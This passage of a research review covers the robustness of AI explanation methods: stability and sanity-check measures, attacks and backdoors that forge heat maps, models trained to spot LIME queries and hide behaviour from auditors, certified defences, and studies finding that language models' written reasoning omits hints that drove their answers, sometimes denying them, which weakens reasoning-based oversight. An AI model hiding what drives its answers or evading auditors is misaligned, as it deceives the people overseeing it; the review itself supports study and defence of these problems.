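|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Elangovan and Ting emphasise overlap as the measure of stability. By this measure, InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is with Grad-CAM++. They conclude that anyone claiming stability should name the explanation method. Their figures suggest that they should name the measure too, because ResNet50V2 comes last by overlap with both methods but first by correlation with both.

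### Which inputs count as similar?

Two images that look alike to a person can be very different to a network. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network misclassified about half of the copies of an image when random noise of up to 0.05 was added, and 85% when the noise was raised to 0.06. If the explanations of such copies differ, the cause may be the network rather than the explanation method.

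Kiourti and colleagues therefore count two inputs as similar only if the model's scores for the predicted class are also close:

|F_y(x) − F_y(x̃)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x̃‖ ≤ ρ

Here F_y is the score for the predicted class y, and δ and ρ are limits. A small image generator is trained to produce such inputs, and the new measure is the average distance between their explanations. It was tested on chest X-rays with two networks, one that was 94.5% accurate and a badly trained one that was 76.5% accurate. Under an older sensitivity measure, an explanation method called guided backpropagation ranked third for the good network and last for the bad one. Under the new measure, all the methods ranked in the same order for both networks.

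This removes only some of the network's influence. In the rippled toy model x₂ + 0.1 sin(100x₁), two inputs can have the same output but gradients that give the first feature opposite scores. The new measure would penalize the gradient method for this, although both gradients describe the model correctly. Because the measure is an average, it also doesn't limit the worst case an attacker could find.

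### Why stability is not enough

A program that displays the same heat map for every X-ray is useless, yet it satisfies all twelve of Noppel's definitions, including the ones that are too strict to use.

In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) found a similar case when comparing explanation methods on medical images. One method was a control that assigned random scores to image patches. Its stability, measured as cosine similarity under slight noise, was 1.000, presumably because the software reused the same random scores, but its faithfulness score was only 0.005. Patch occlusion, which covers each patch in turn and records the change in the output, had the highest faithfulness score in the comparison (0.602) and the lowest stability (0.908).

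Kiourti and colleagues saw a similar pattern. They measured faithfulness by replacing groups of features with neutral values and checking whether the output fell in proportion to the features' scores. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method and the least faithful. They ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness. Their results don't settle that, but they are a good reason to report both.

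### Randomisation tests

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the test that replaces a model's learned parameters with random ones, and a second test that shuffles the labels of the training data. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise them, but this doesn't help it classify new images. If its heat maps match those of a network trained on the correct labels, the second network's maps can't be showing what it learned from those labels.

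Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed as Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network layer by layer, starting at the output, and they looked much like those from an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

For integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the result depended on whether the rank correlation included the signs of the scores. The correlation stayed high without the signs, but with them it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

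Later researchers have mostly accepted that an explanation should depend on the model, but they have found problems with the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed under these conditions, so its earlier failure may have had more to do with the task than with the method.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identified two further problems with randomisation tests in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, noise passes easily, because unrelated maps have zero covariance and an SSIM close to zero, which the test counts as a success. Second, randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful map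 should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation did better than gradient maps in tests that cover parts of an image and measure how the output changes. They concluded that randomisation tests shouldn't be used to rank methods.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the parameter test. One version averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that a noisy method gains less of an advantage. The other avoids comparing maps altogether and calculates how much more complex they become when the whole network is random:

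(complexity after − complexity before) / complexity before

No method came out best across all the networks and datasets.

Whether an explanation method passes a test can still depend on how similarity is measured. When Angelakis randomised a network completely, the cosine similarity between its old and new maps was 0.963, which looks like a clear failure because the maps should have changed. But the overlap between their top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The maps were so smooth that even unrelated ones had a high cosine similarity.

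Researchers now tend to use randomisation as one check among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. Binder and colleagues' argument about the lake suggests that even "necessary" may be too strong if only the top layers are random. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both tests to networks that locate objects in an image, the kind the aerial tool would probably use.

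The same idea has been useful beyond heat maps, for example with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity down into features that people can try to interpret. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions that were partly fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of whether editing the features changed the network's behaviour as intended. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

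### Should different methods agree?

There is usually no correct heat map to compare an explanation with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose checking for consistency instead, in two stages. Each method must first be robust by itself. If z is an input together with the model's output, then for suitable limits a, b, a′ and b′:

- similar cases have similar explanations: d(z₁, z₂) < a ⇒ D(h(z₁), h(z₂)) < b
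- different cases have different explanations: d(z₁, z₂) > a′ ⇒ D(h(z₁), h(z₂)) > b′

The constant heat map fails the condition that different cases should receive different explanations. Schuster and Boge count Adebayo and colleagues' results as failures of the same kind, except that the models differ rather than the inputs. They also allow a weaker version of the condition with occasional exceptions, since two patients may rightly receive the same explanation.

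The methods that pass must then agree with each other. For a second method g, with φ converting its explanations into a comparable form, the condition is

D(h(z), φ(g(z))) < c

They also shouldn't agree when one method explains one case and the other explains a very different case.

Schuster and Boge warn that several methods can agree and all be wrong, so they test each method separately first. Agreement is also weak evidence if the methods are closely related. Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the image gave almost identical results in several of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so both maps show the image's outlines whatever the model has learned.

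Unlike Schuster and Boge, Elangovan and Ting don't think that explanation methods have to agree, because different methods calculate different things. They hold this view even though they cite a survey in which 84% of practitioners had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. They seem to be right about some pairs of methods. When a probability has levelled off near 1, a gradient map is almost blank while Shapley values can still be large, and neither is mistaken. Schuster and Boge require agreement only between methods with the same explanatory goal, but "explain this prediction" is too broad a goal to rule out such cases.

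Their proposal is also purely conceptual. The limits still have to be set for each application, and nobody has yet shown how well passing both stages predicts a correct explanation.

### When the requirements conflict

The hospital wants the heat map to stay the same when an attacker tries to move it without changing the diagnosis, but to change when an attacker makes the tool miss a pneumothorax, because the change would reveal the attack.

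A definition that only covers pairs of images with the same predicted class deals with the misplaced heat map, but it doesn't apply when the diagnosis changes. Noppel shows that removing the class condition can make matters worse. All nearby images must then have similar heat maps, even those whose diagnosis the attacker has changed, which is what an attacker who wants an ordinary-looking heat map needs.

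Requiring the heat map to change by some minimum amount whenever the diagnosis does would not hinder an attacker who wants to change the diagnosis and doesn't care which new heat map appears. It would also do little to help the hospital's radiologist, who sees only the altered scan and has no original heat map for comparison.

Schuster and Boge's conditions run into the same difficulty. An X-ray and its altered copy look similar but receive different diagnoses, so it isn't obvious whether their explanations should be similar or different. Schuster and Boge suggest that differences in the input and the output could be measured separately. Someone would still have to decide which counts for more, and that depends on which attack the hospital is more worried about.

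## Can explanations be protected, and can the protection be proved?

Most defences make the model less sensitive, because a fragile network produces fragile heat maps. Others change the explanation method, and a few come with a mathematical guarantee. Nearly all defences deal with attacks on the input, and far less work addresses tampered models.

### Smoother models

The units that put kinks in ordinary image networks are called ReLUs, and their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The defence that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed replaces them with a rounded version called softplus:

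softplus(x) = (1/β) × log(1 + e^(βx))

The parameter β sets how sharply the curve bends. At β = 8, the slope rises from about 0.02 at x = −0.5 to about 0.98 at x = 0.5. At very large β, the curve is almost identical to the ReLU.

SmoothGrad has a similar effect, but it needs a separate pass through the network for each noisy copy. Noppel considers Softplus the better choice because it needs only one pass.

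Developers can also penalise curvature during training. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives and measures how fast the gradient changes. Adding up its size along a path from x to x̃ limits the total change:

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x̃)‖ ≤ ∫ ‖H‖ along the path

In the rippled toy model x₂ + 0.1 sin(100x₁), the second derivative with respect to x₁ integrates to −10 between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 0.0157, which is the change in the first input's score. A penalty that shrank the ripple to a tenth of its height would reduce the score's fall from 10 to 1 and barely change the output.

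The full Hessian for a 224 × 224 colour image has about 23 billion entries, so developers approximate it, penalise only the strongest curvature, or keep the network's weights small, which limits the curvature indirectly. Proofs about the gradient don't automatically cover the heat maps people use. Grad-CAM, for example, also depends on where the filters respond.

### Training against altered explanations

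A more direct approach adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the explanation of an altered image differs from that of the original. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the image. Two of them, the Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) and ATEX, do not search for the worst-case alteration. CRC adds random noise and compares the gradients before and after. ATEX moves the image in directions perpendicular to the gradient and trains the model's output to stay constant in those directions.

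Adversarial training does search for it. In each round, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the results:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image, ε for the limit on the size of that change and L for the model's error. The attacker chooses δ to make the error as large as possible, and the developer chooses θ to make that largest error as small as possible.

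Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. They attack the model's prediction and then penalise changes in both the class probabilities and the Grad-CAM map. Another penalty pulls the map towards the part of the image that should matter. On photographs from the Caltech101 collection, their model was 98.2% accurate under attack, compared with 77.4% for the best of seven other methods. On LabelMe, the figures were 55.7% and 7.3%. Training took 16% longer.

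All of these test attacks targeted predictions, so the results provide little evidence about whether an attacker could still change the heat map. Chen and colleagues report that removing any part of their objective made either the predictions less robust or the explanations worse. But none of the seven other methods was ordinary adversarial training, so it is unclear how much a developer gains by including explanations.

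Noppel made that comparison on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, using one small network and Grad-CAM explanations. The experiments covered three established kinds of adversarial training (PGD-AT, TRADES and MART), which ignore explanations, and an explanation-aware version of each that Noppel built and marked with an X. They also included RAR, an older method that penalises the difference between the clean and altered explanations.

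The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels. In some attacks, the attacker tried to produce a heat map in the shape of a square, which no normal explanation resembles. Seven people judged sample maps to establish how closely a map had to match the square to count as forged. Noppel then retuned the attacks for every defended network and ran them for 500 steps.

Ordinary adversarial training did as well as the explanation-aware versions or better. When the attacker tried to draw the square without changing the prediction, all three ordinary methods reduced the share of forged maps to 0%, although their training had never included an attack on an explanation. CRC and ATEX failed this test. The results for the explanation-aware methods depended on which attacks the developer had trained against:

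| Attacks used in training | X-PGD-AT | RAR | X-MART | X-TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prediction only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Change the prediction, keep the explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Keep the prediction, change the explanation | 99–100% | 98–99% | 33–69% | 0–3% |
| Change both | 1–2% | 0–1% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of heat maps the attacker could still forge. Ranges cover two versions of the training attack, one that aimed for the square and one that aimed for any large change.

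For three of the four methods, training on attacks against the explanation was the worst defense against such attacks. Noppel leaves the reason open. One possibility is that training on attacks against the prediction flattens the steepest parts of the model, where heat maps are also easiest to change.

Protection also carried over to new targets. Models trained against maps that highlighted the left half of the image resisted attempts to highlight the right half, and vice versa.

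The original networks classified about 92% of unaltered images correctly, and the explanation-aware methods lowered that accuracy by 5 to 21 percentage points. Their one advantage over the ordinary methods was that they tended to lose less accuracy, but they took about six times as long to train. A hospital would find even a 5-point loss hard to accept.

The predictions remained much easier to attack than the heat maps. Most of the adversarially trained networks were a little over 40% accurate under attacks on the prediction alone, up from 0% without a defence. The results also may not hold for X-rays, since Ghorbani and colleagues found larger images easier to attack.

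### Changing the explanation method

An attack on one explanation method often fails against another, so a defender can average several methods or pick one at random for each image. If an attack changes only one of three explanation maps, two thirds of their average is unaffected.

Averaging works less well when the explanation methods are closely related. Noppel found that attacks carried over between two methods related to Grad-CAM, and also built a backdoor that fooled three explanation methods at once. Averaging therefore makes a successful attack harder but still possible, particularly if the attacker knows which methods are being averaged.

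Another option is to correct the explanation afterwards. Real X-rays make up a tiny part of all possible images, and a gradient can point in many directions that lead away from anything that looks like an X-ray. Tangent space projection removes the part of the gradient that points in those directions. The correction depends only on a set of real images, so it could in principle work even when somebody has tampered with the model.

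LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, because they query the model with artificial inputs. A dishonest provider can train a model to recognise these inputs by their greyed-out patches and give harmless answers to them. The auditor then gets an explanation of behaviour that real patients never encounter. Noppel and colleagues have shown that an attacker can do this even by poisoning the training data with examples that resemble LIME's queries.

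The obvious remedy is to query the model with realistic inputs, which are harder to tell apart from real ones. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) list three proposals for more robust sampling and one that uses anomaly detection to find altered inputs.

Realistic queries probably wouldn't stop every attack of this kind. LIME fits its formula to the model's probabilities, while an acceptance test usually counts correct labels. A model that reports a pneumothorax with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9 still gives the same label. An attacker can therefore change the explanation by changing the probabilities, and the model loses no accuracy as long as the labels stay the same.

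### Models that explain themselves

An inherently interpretable model has no separate explanation method to attack. One example is XSEC, which Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026) present in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*. It works on tables of security data, such as the properties of PDF files that may contain malware.

XSEC learns ten typical patterns, or prototypes, for each class. Each prototype has a mask that selects a few features. The network compares the selected features of a new file with each prototype and classifies the file using only the resulting similarity scores. The explanation adds up the masks mᵢ of the best-matching prototypes, weighted by their scores sᵢ:

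w = Σᵢ sᵢ mᵢ

Suppose the best match has a score of 2 and uses the number of links and the number of images, while the next has a score of 1 and uses only the number of links. The number of links then gets an importance of 3, and the number of images gets 2.

XSEC's accuracy averaged 97.3% across five datasets and was never more than 2.6 percentage points behind the best of the other networks. Shreekumar and colleagues also report perfect stability, but by this they mean that the same file gets the same explanation each time, which is a narrower property than resistance to changed inputs. Six of the nine other explanation methods in their main comparison achieved this too. LIME didn't, because it samples randomly. Two runs on the same input agreed on only 12% to 56% of the ten most important features, depending on the dataset.

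A test on phishing websites is more relevant to security. After an attack that almost always left the predicted label unchanged, the old and new explanations had a cosine similarity of 0.13 for LIME and 0.75 for XSEC. XSEC's explanations may have changed much less partly because its masks are fixed after training, so an attacker can only change how XSEC combines them. Shreekumar and colleagues caution that the result doesn't establish robustness against adaptive attacks.

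XSEC's predictions were not especially secure. The strongest attack changed 52% of them, compared with 84% for ProtoPNet, an older network that also uses prototypes. A simpler attack with the same size limit changed 47% of XSEC's predictions and 41% of ProtoPNet's.

Building the explanation into the model doesn't prevent tampering either. Noppel mentions preliminary backdoors that manipulate ProtoPNet's explanations. XSEC has no obvious use in the X-ray reader or the aerial tool, because its masks select columns in a table, and a pixel position, unlike a column, has no fixed meaning.

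### How a guarantee works

An experiment can show that particular attacks failed. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit can succeed. The most widely used technique is randomised smoothing, which works with almost any classifier because it treats the model as a black box:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise of strength σ to each.
2. Let the model classify every copy.
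3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate a cautious lower estimate pA of the winner's share of the votes and a cautious upper estimate pB of the runner-up's share.
5. Calculate the radius within which the winner cannot change:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

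The proof works because the cloud of noisy copies around the original image overlaps the cloud around the attacker's altered image, so a small move can't change the vote much. In the worst case, a move of length r lowers the winner's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). At r = 0.64, this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28), which is 0.5. The runner-up's share has also risen to 0.5, so any larger move could change the result.

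The radius is measured as the square root of the summed squares of all the changes in pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows a single value to change by 0.64. If the change is spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, each can change by less than half a brightness step. An attack that changes every value by the full 8 steps allowed has a length of about 12, or 19 times the radius.

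The guarantee also applies to the vote, not the original model, so a hospital can rely on it only if the radiologist sees the result of the vote. More noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify.

### Certifying each pixel

Early certificates for explanations gave one number per image, such as a minimum top-k overlap between the original and altered maps. A radiologist couldn't tell from that number which part of the map was safe to rely on. Anani and colleagues certify individual pixels by treating the heat map as a segmentation, in which every pixel belongs to a class.

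The method first classes the pixels with the top K% of scores as important and the rest as unimportant. It then computes heat maps for 100 noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel falls into each class. If more than 75% of the copies agree, after an allowance for sampling error, the pixel gets that class. Otherwise the method abstains. The finished map shows important, unimportant and uncertain pixels in three colours.

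With two classes, the shares are τ and 1 − τ, and the formula for the radius simplifies to

R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

The main experiments used σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.10. No certified pixel changes class within that radius. This result holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the votes are a sample.

Anani and colleagues compared 12 explanation methods on five image networks, using 100 photographs. They could certify almost no pixels for most gradient-based methods applied directly to the input. The best results came from RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the effect on the output, and LRP, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer. All methods were more robust when applied to the network's last layer and the result enlarged, but this produces a coarser map.

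One test checked whether the certified pixels were also in the right place, using four photographs of different things arranged in a square and an explanation of only one of them. When only the top 10% of pixels counted as important, RISE, LRP and occlusion, which covers patches of the image, put nearly all of their certified important pixels in the correct photograph.

At the last layer, the gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels, but the location of those pixels was no better than chance, because both methods drew much the same grid on every image. Removing the pixels they marked still made the network lose confidence quickly. Anani and colleagues suspect that cutting a grid out of a photograph disrupts the network regardless of what the grid covers. A test that removes the pixels a map marks as important can therefore make a useless map look faithful.

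A radius of 0.10 is very small compared with the attack of length 12, which is about 120 times as long. Certifying against that attack with the same voting threshold would require noise with σ = 18, which would make an X-ray with values from 0 to 1 unreadable. Certification also takes a lot of computation. LIME wasn't among the 12 methods, but at 2,000 queries per explanation, it would need 200,000 queries to certify one image. The certificate covers only the map, so the diagnosis would need a separate certificate.

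### Soft stability

Another kind of guarantee assumes that a good explanation should be enough to support the prediction. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network recognises a loggerhead turtle from the image patches that LIME selected, but changes its answer to "coral reef" when three more patches are revealed.

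They hide everything except the selected features and then reveal up to r more at random. The stability rate is the probability that the prediction stays the same:

τᵣ = Pr[ prediction with the extra features = prediction without them ]

An older definition, hard stability, requires the prediction to stay the same under every possible addition. Checking this quickly becomes impractical. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three of the others.

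Soft stability needs only a sample. Each random addition either preserves the prediction or doesn't, so estimating the rate is like estimating how often a biased coin lands on heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, says that the estimate from N trials is wrong by more than ε with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For that probability to be no more than δ, the number of trials must satisfy

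N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.1 with 90% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.1. This gives ln(20) / 0.02, or about 149.8, so 150 trials are enough. If the prediction survived 135 of them, the estimated rate would be 0.90 and the true rate would probably be at least 0.80. The number of trials doesn't depend on the size of the image, but halving the error would take four times as many.

Jin and colleagues also describe a way to certify hard stability by sampling. If 22 random additions all preserve the prediction, we can be 90% confident that at most 10% of possible additions would change it. This is much weaker than a guarantee that no addition would change it. With 530,000 possible additions, up to 53,000 could still change the prediction, and an attacker would need to find only one.

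In tests on 2,000 photographs, explanations from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based ones, and every method did better than a random selection of patches. The methods were harder to tell apart on short texts. Averaging the model's predictions over randomly masked inputs often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, as long as each feature had at least a 50% chance of staying unmasked.

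Soft stability could help a hospital choose between explanation methods. It doesn't show whether an attacker can move the heat map, because it varies only how much of the image is revealed. It also has the same problem as LIME with hidden patches, since an X-ray with three quarters of its area missing is unlike anything in the model's training data.

### What the guarantees leave out

A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover large ones. Suppose an enemy paints a truck's roof, changing a block of 20 × 20 pixels by half the brightness range in every colour. That change has a length of about 17, far outside either radius, although it affects less than 1% of the image. Tilting the camera slightly can also change many pixels by a large amount.

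Certificates do not show whether anyone has tampered with the model. If somebody has poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor, randomised smoothing certifies the behaviour of the corrupted model. The aerial tool could have a valid certificate for every ordinary photograph and still miss any truck with the painted square.

There are few defences against this kind of tampering. Developers can try to remove ordinary backdoors by alternately deleting parts of the network and retraining it on clean data. Noppel points out that this method relies on the trigger strongly activating particular units, which may not happen when an attacker changes only the explanations. One defence designed for manipulated explanations replaces the network's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it, but it is not yet known whether this works against an attacker who expects it.

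The guarantee also does not cover faithfulness. A heat map that was the same for every input would receive a perfect certificate at any radius, and the grid patterns in the pixel-level experiments are close to a real example.

A guarantee based on a correct theorem can still be wrong if the verification software has bugs. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which combines a review of robustness testing with a set of testing tools, cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

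### Defences that only looked strong

The evidence for an uncertified defence is only as good as the attacks used to test it, and research on defending predictions has a poor record of such testing. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single machine-learning conference. These defences hid or distorted the gradients that attackers follow but left the models vulnerable.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the image reaches the network. The output then changes in steps as a pixel gets brighter, and the gradient on each step is zero. An attack that follows the gradient fails, so the defence appears to work. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace the steps with a straight line when calculating the gradient, and the network is then almost as vulnerable as before.

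The same mistake is easy to make with explanations. A ReLU network's gradient is constant between its kinks, so an attacker who wants to change a gradient map has no slope to follow. Attackers usually replace ReLU with softplus while calculating the attack, then restore it. A tester who didn't know this could wrongly conclude that ordinary networks have very robust gradient maps.

Noppel's experiments show how much the choice of attack matters. In one test on undefended networks, the attacker tried to change the prediction and make the heat map show the square at the same time. Pushing the prediction away from the correct class as hard as possible forged only 23% of the heat maps, because this goal overwhelmed the other. Pushing it towards the most likely wrong class forged 99%. Forging the explanation also took at least 200 steps to reach full strength, while the attack on the prediction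 levelled off much sooner, so a short test would have made the heat maps look safer than they were.

An adaptive test therefore has to include the whole defence. If the defence averages several explanation methods, the attack should target the average. If the defence makes random choices, the attack has to sample them many times. Talluri recommends at least 50 draws for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Those defences had seemed robust until researchers calculated their gradients correctly and sampled enough of the random choices. Attacks still succeeded when the defences took a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

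Established methods need the same scrutiny. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In all but one case, accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the training method TRADES can hide gradients under certain settings.

TRADES was among the methods that best protected heat maps in Noppel's experiments. Tuning the attacks separately for each network makes a false result less likely, but all the attacks used gradients. Testing with an attack that doesn't use them would make the finding more reliable.

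Robust accuracy is still far below ordinary accuracy, and it depends heavily on which changes the attacker can make. In a 2023 comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack, accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing. Talluri reports that leading models on CIFAR-10 have a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of change. A defence that resists faint changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels a lot, for example by putting paint on a truck's roof.

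## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

Heat maps and feature scores come from a fixed calculation that an engineer can repeat. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by predicting the next piece of text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the cause of the answer. Many researchers still treat the text as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers using chain of thought, the technique of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, presented this text as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

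### What each kind of explanation is evidence of

A language model can write a plausible justification for almost any answer, so the rationale it gives with or after an answer is weak evidence of what led to that answer. If an assistant recommends photographing a bridge "because three reports mention new traffic", a reader can check whether three reports mention it, but confirming this wouldn't establish that the reports led to the recommendation.

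Reasoning text comes before the answer, and each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next word. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, which a rationale written afterwards can't, but it may not. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which the internal activity of models showed that they had settled on an answer early and then kept producing reasoning.

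Researchers can examine a language model's internal activity without relying on what the model writes. As the model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations, which a separate tool translates into something a person can read. The result is evidence of what information the network held at that point, but it doesn't establish whether that information affected the answer.

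### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers usually test faithfulness by giving a model the same question with and without a hint. If the model switches to the answer the hint suggests, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 by planting misleading cues in prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority figure (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written explanations didn't mention them.

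In 2025, Chen and other researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate honesty. In another experiment, training with rewards made the models use hints more, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question, although its answer demonstrably depended on one.

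Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available parameters, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The written hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and two automatic methods then checked whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel of three models |
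|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All written hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods differ by 43 percentage points for the professor's opinion. The keyword search counted any reasoning that mentioned the opinion, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. As with heat maps, a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which method produced it.

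The models' scores also varied widely, from 39.7% to 89.9% as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and model size explained almost none of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from 2025, but this is weak evidence of progress because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model itself may have changed.

Users often see only the final answer, where mentions of the hint were much rarer. A rough keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. Some of it may simply reflect the prompts, which told the models to select exactly one answer, since a short reply has little room for anything else.

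### Tasks that need written reasoning

Some researchers think the hint experiments set the wrong standard. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is (A)" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. But a model may need the written text as working memory when it plans something complicated.

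To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, METR chose maths problems that the model had got wrong in ten out of ten attempts and added clues of varying difficulty. One clue was an invented email exchange that gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser. If the model then solved the problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning was plausibly unfaithful.

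That result depends on a generous definition. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step needed to work it out. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", a model passes even if it claims it saw the numbers in a dream, as long as it then multiplies and adds them correctly. When METR required a mention of the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. An intelligence analyst would probably want the stricter definition, because where a number came from can matter more than the arithmetic done with it.

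METR also gave another model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked it to detect whether the answer relied on a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used one and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the rest. At these rates, if only 100 of 10,000 answers relied on a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 376 others.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested more directly whether the text drives the answer. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on hard reasoning tasks. On school maths, the model mostly continued as though the error weren't there. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in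 64.5% of cases on a harder arithmetic task, so the kind of error doesn't explain the difference.

Written reasoning seems to matter more on tasks a model finds difficult, as METR argued. Because the model relies more on its reasoning in these tasks, a false step is more likely to change its answer. A second model, which had extra training in reasoning, followed the planted errors less often.

What counts as difficult also changes as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. METR's experiments used models from 2025, and a clue that required written reasoning then may not require it now. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute,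 reports that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening, which makes visible reasoning a poorer basis for oversight.

Developers may be able to slow this down. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning Z reduces uncertainty H about the output Y:

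I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

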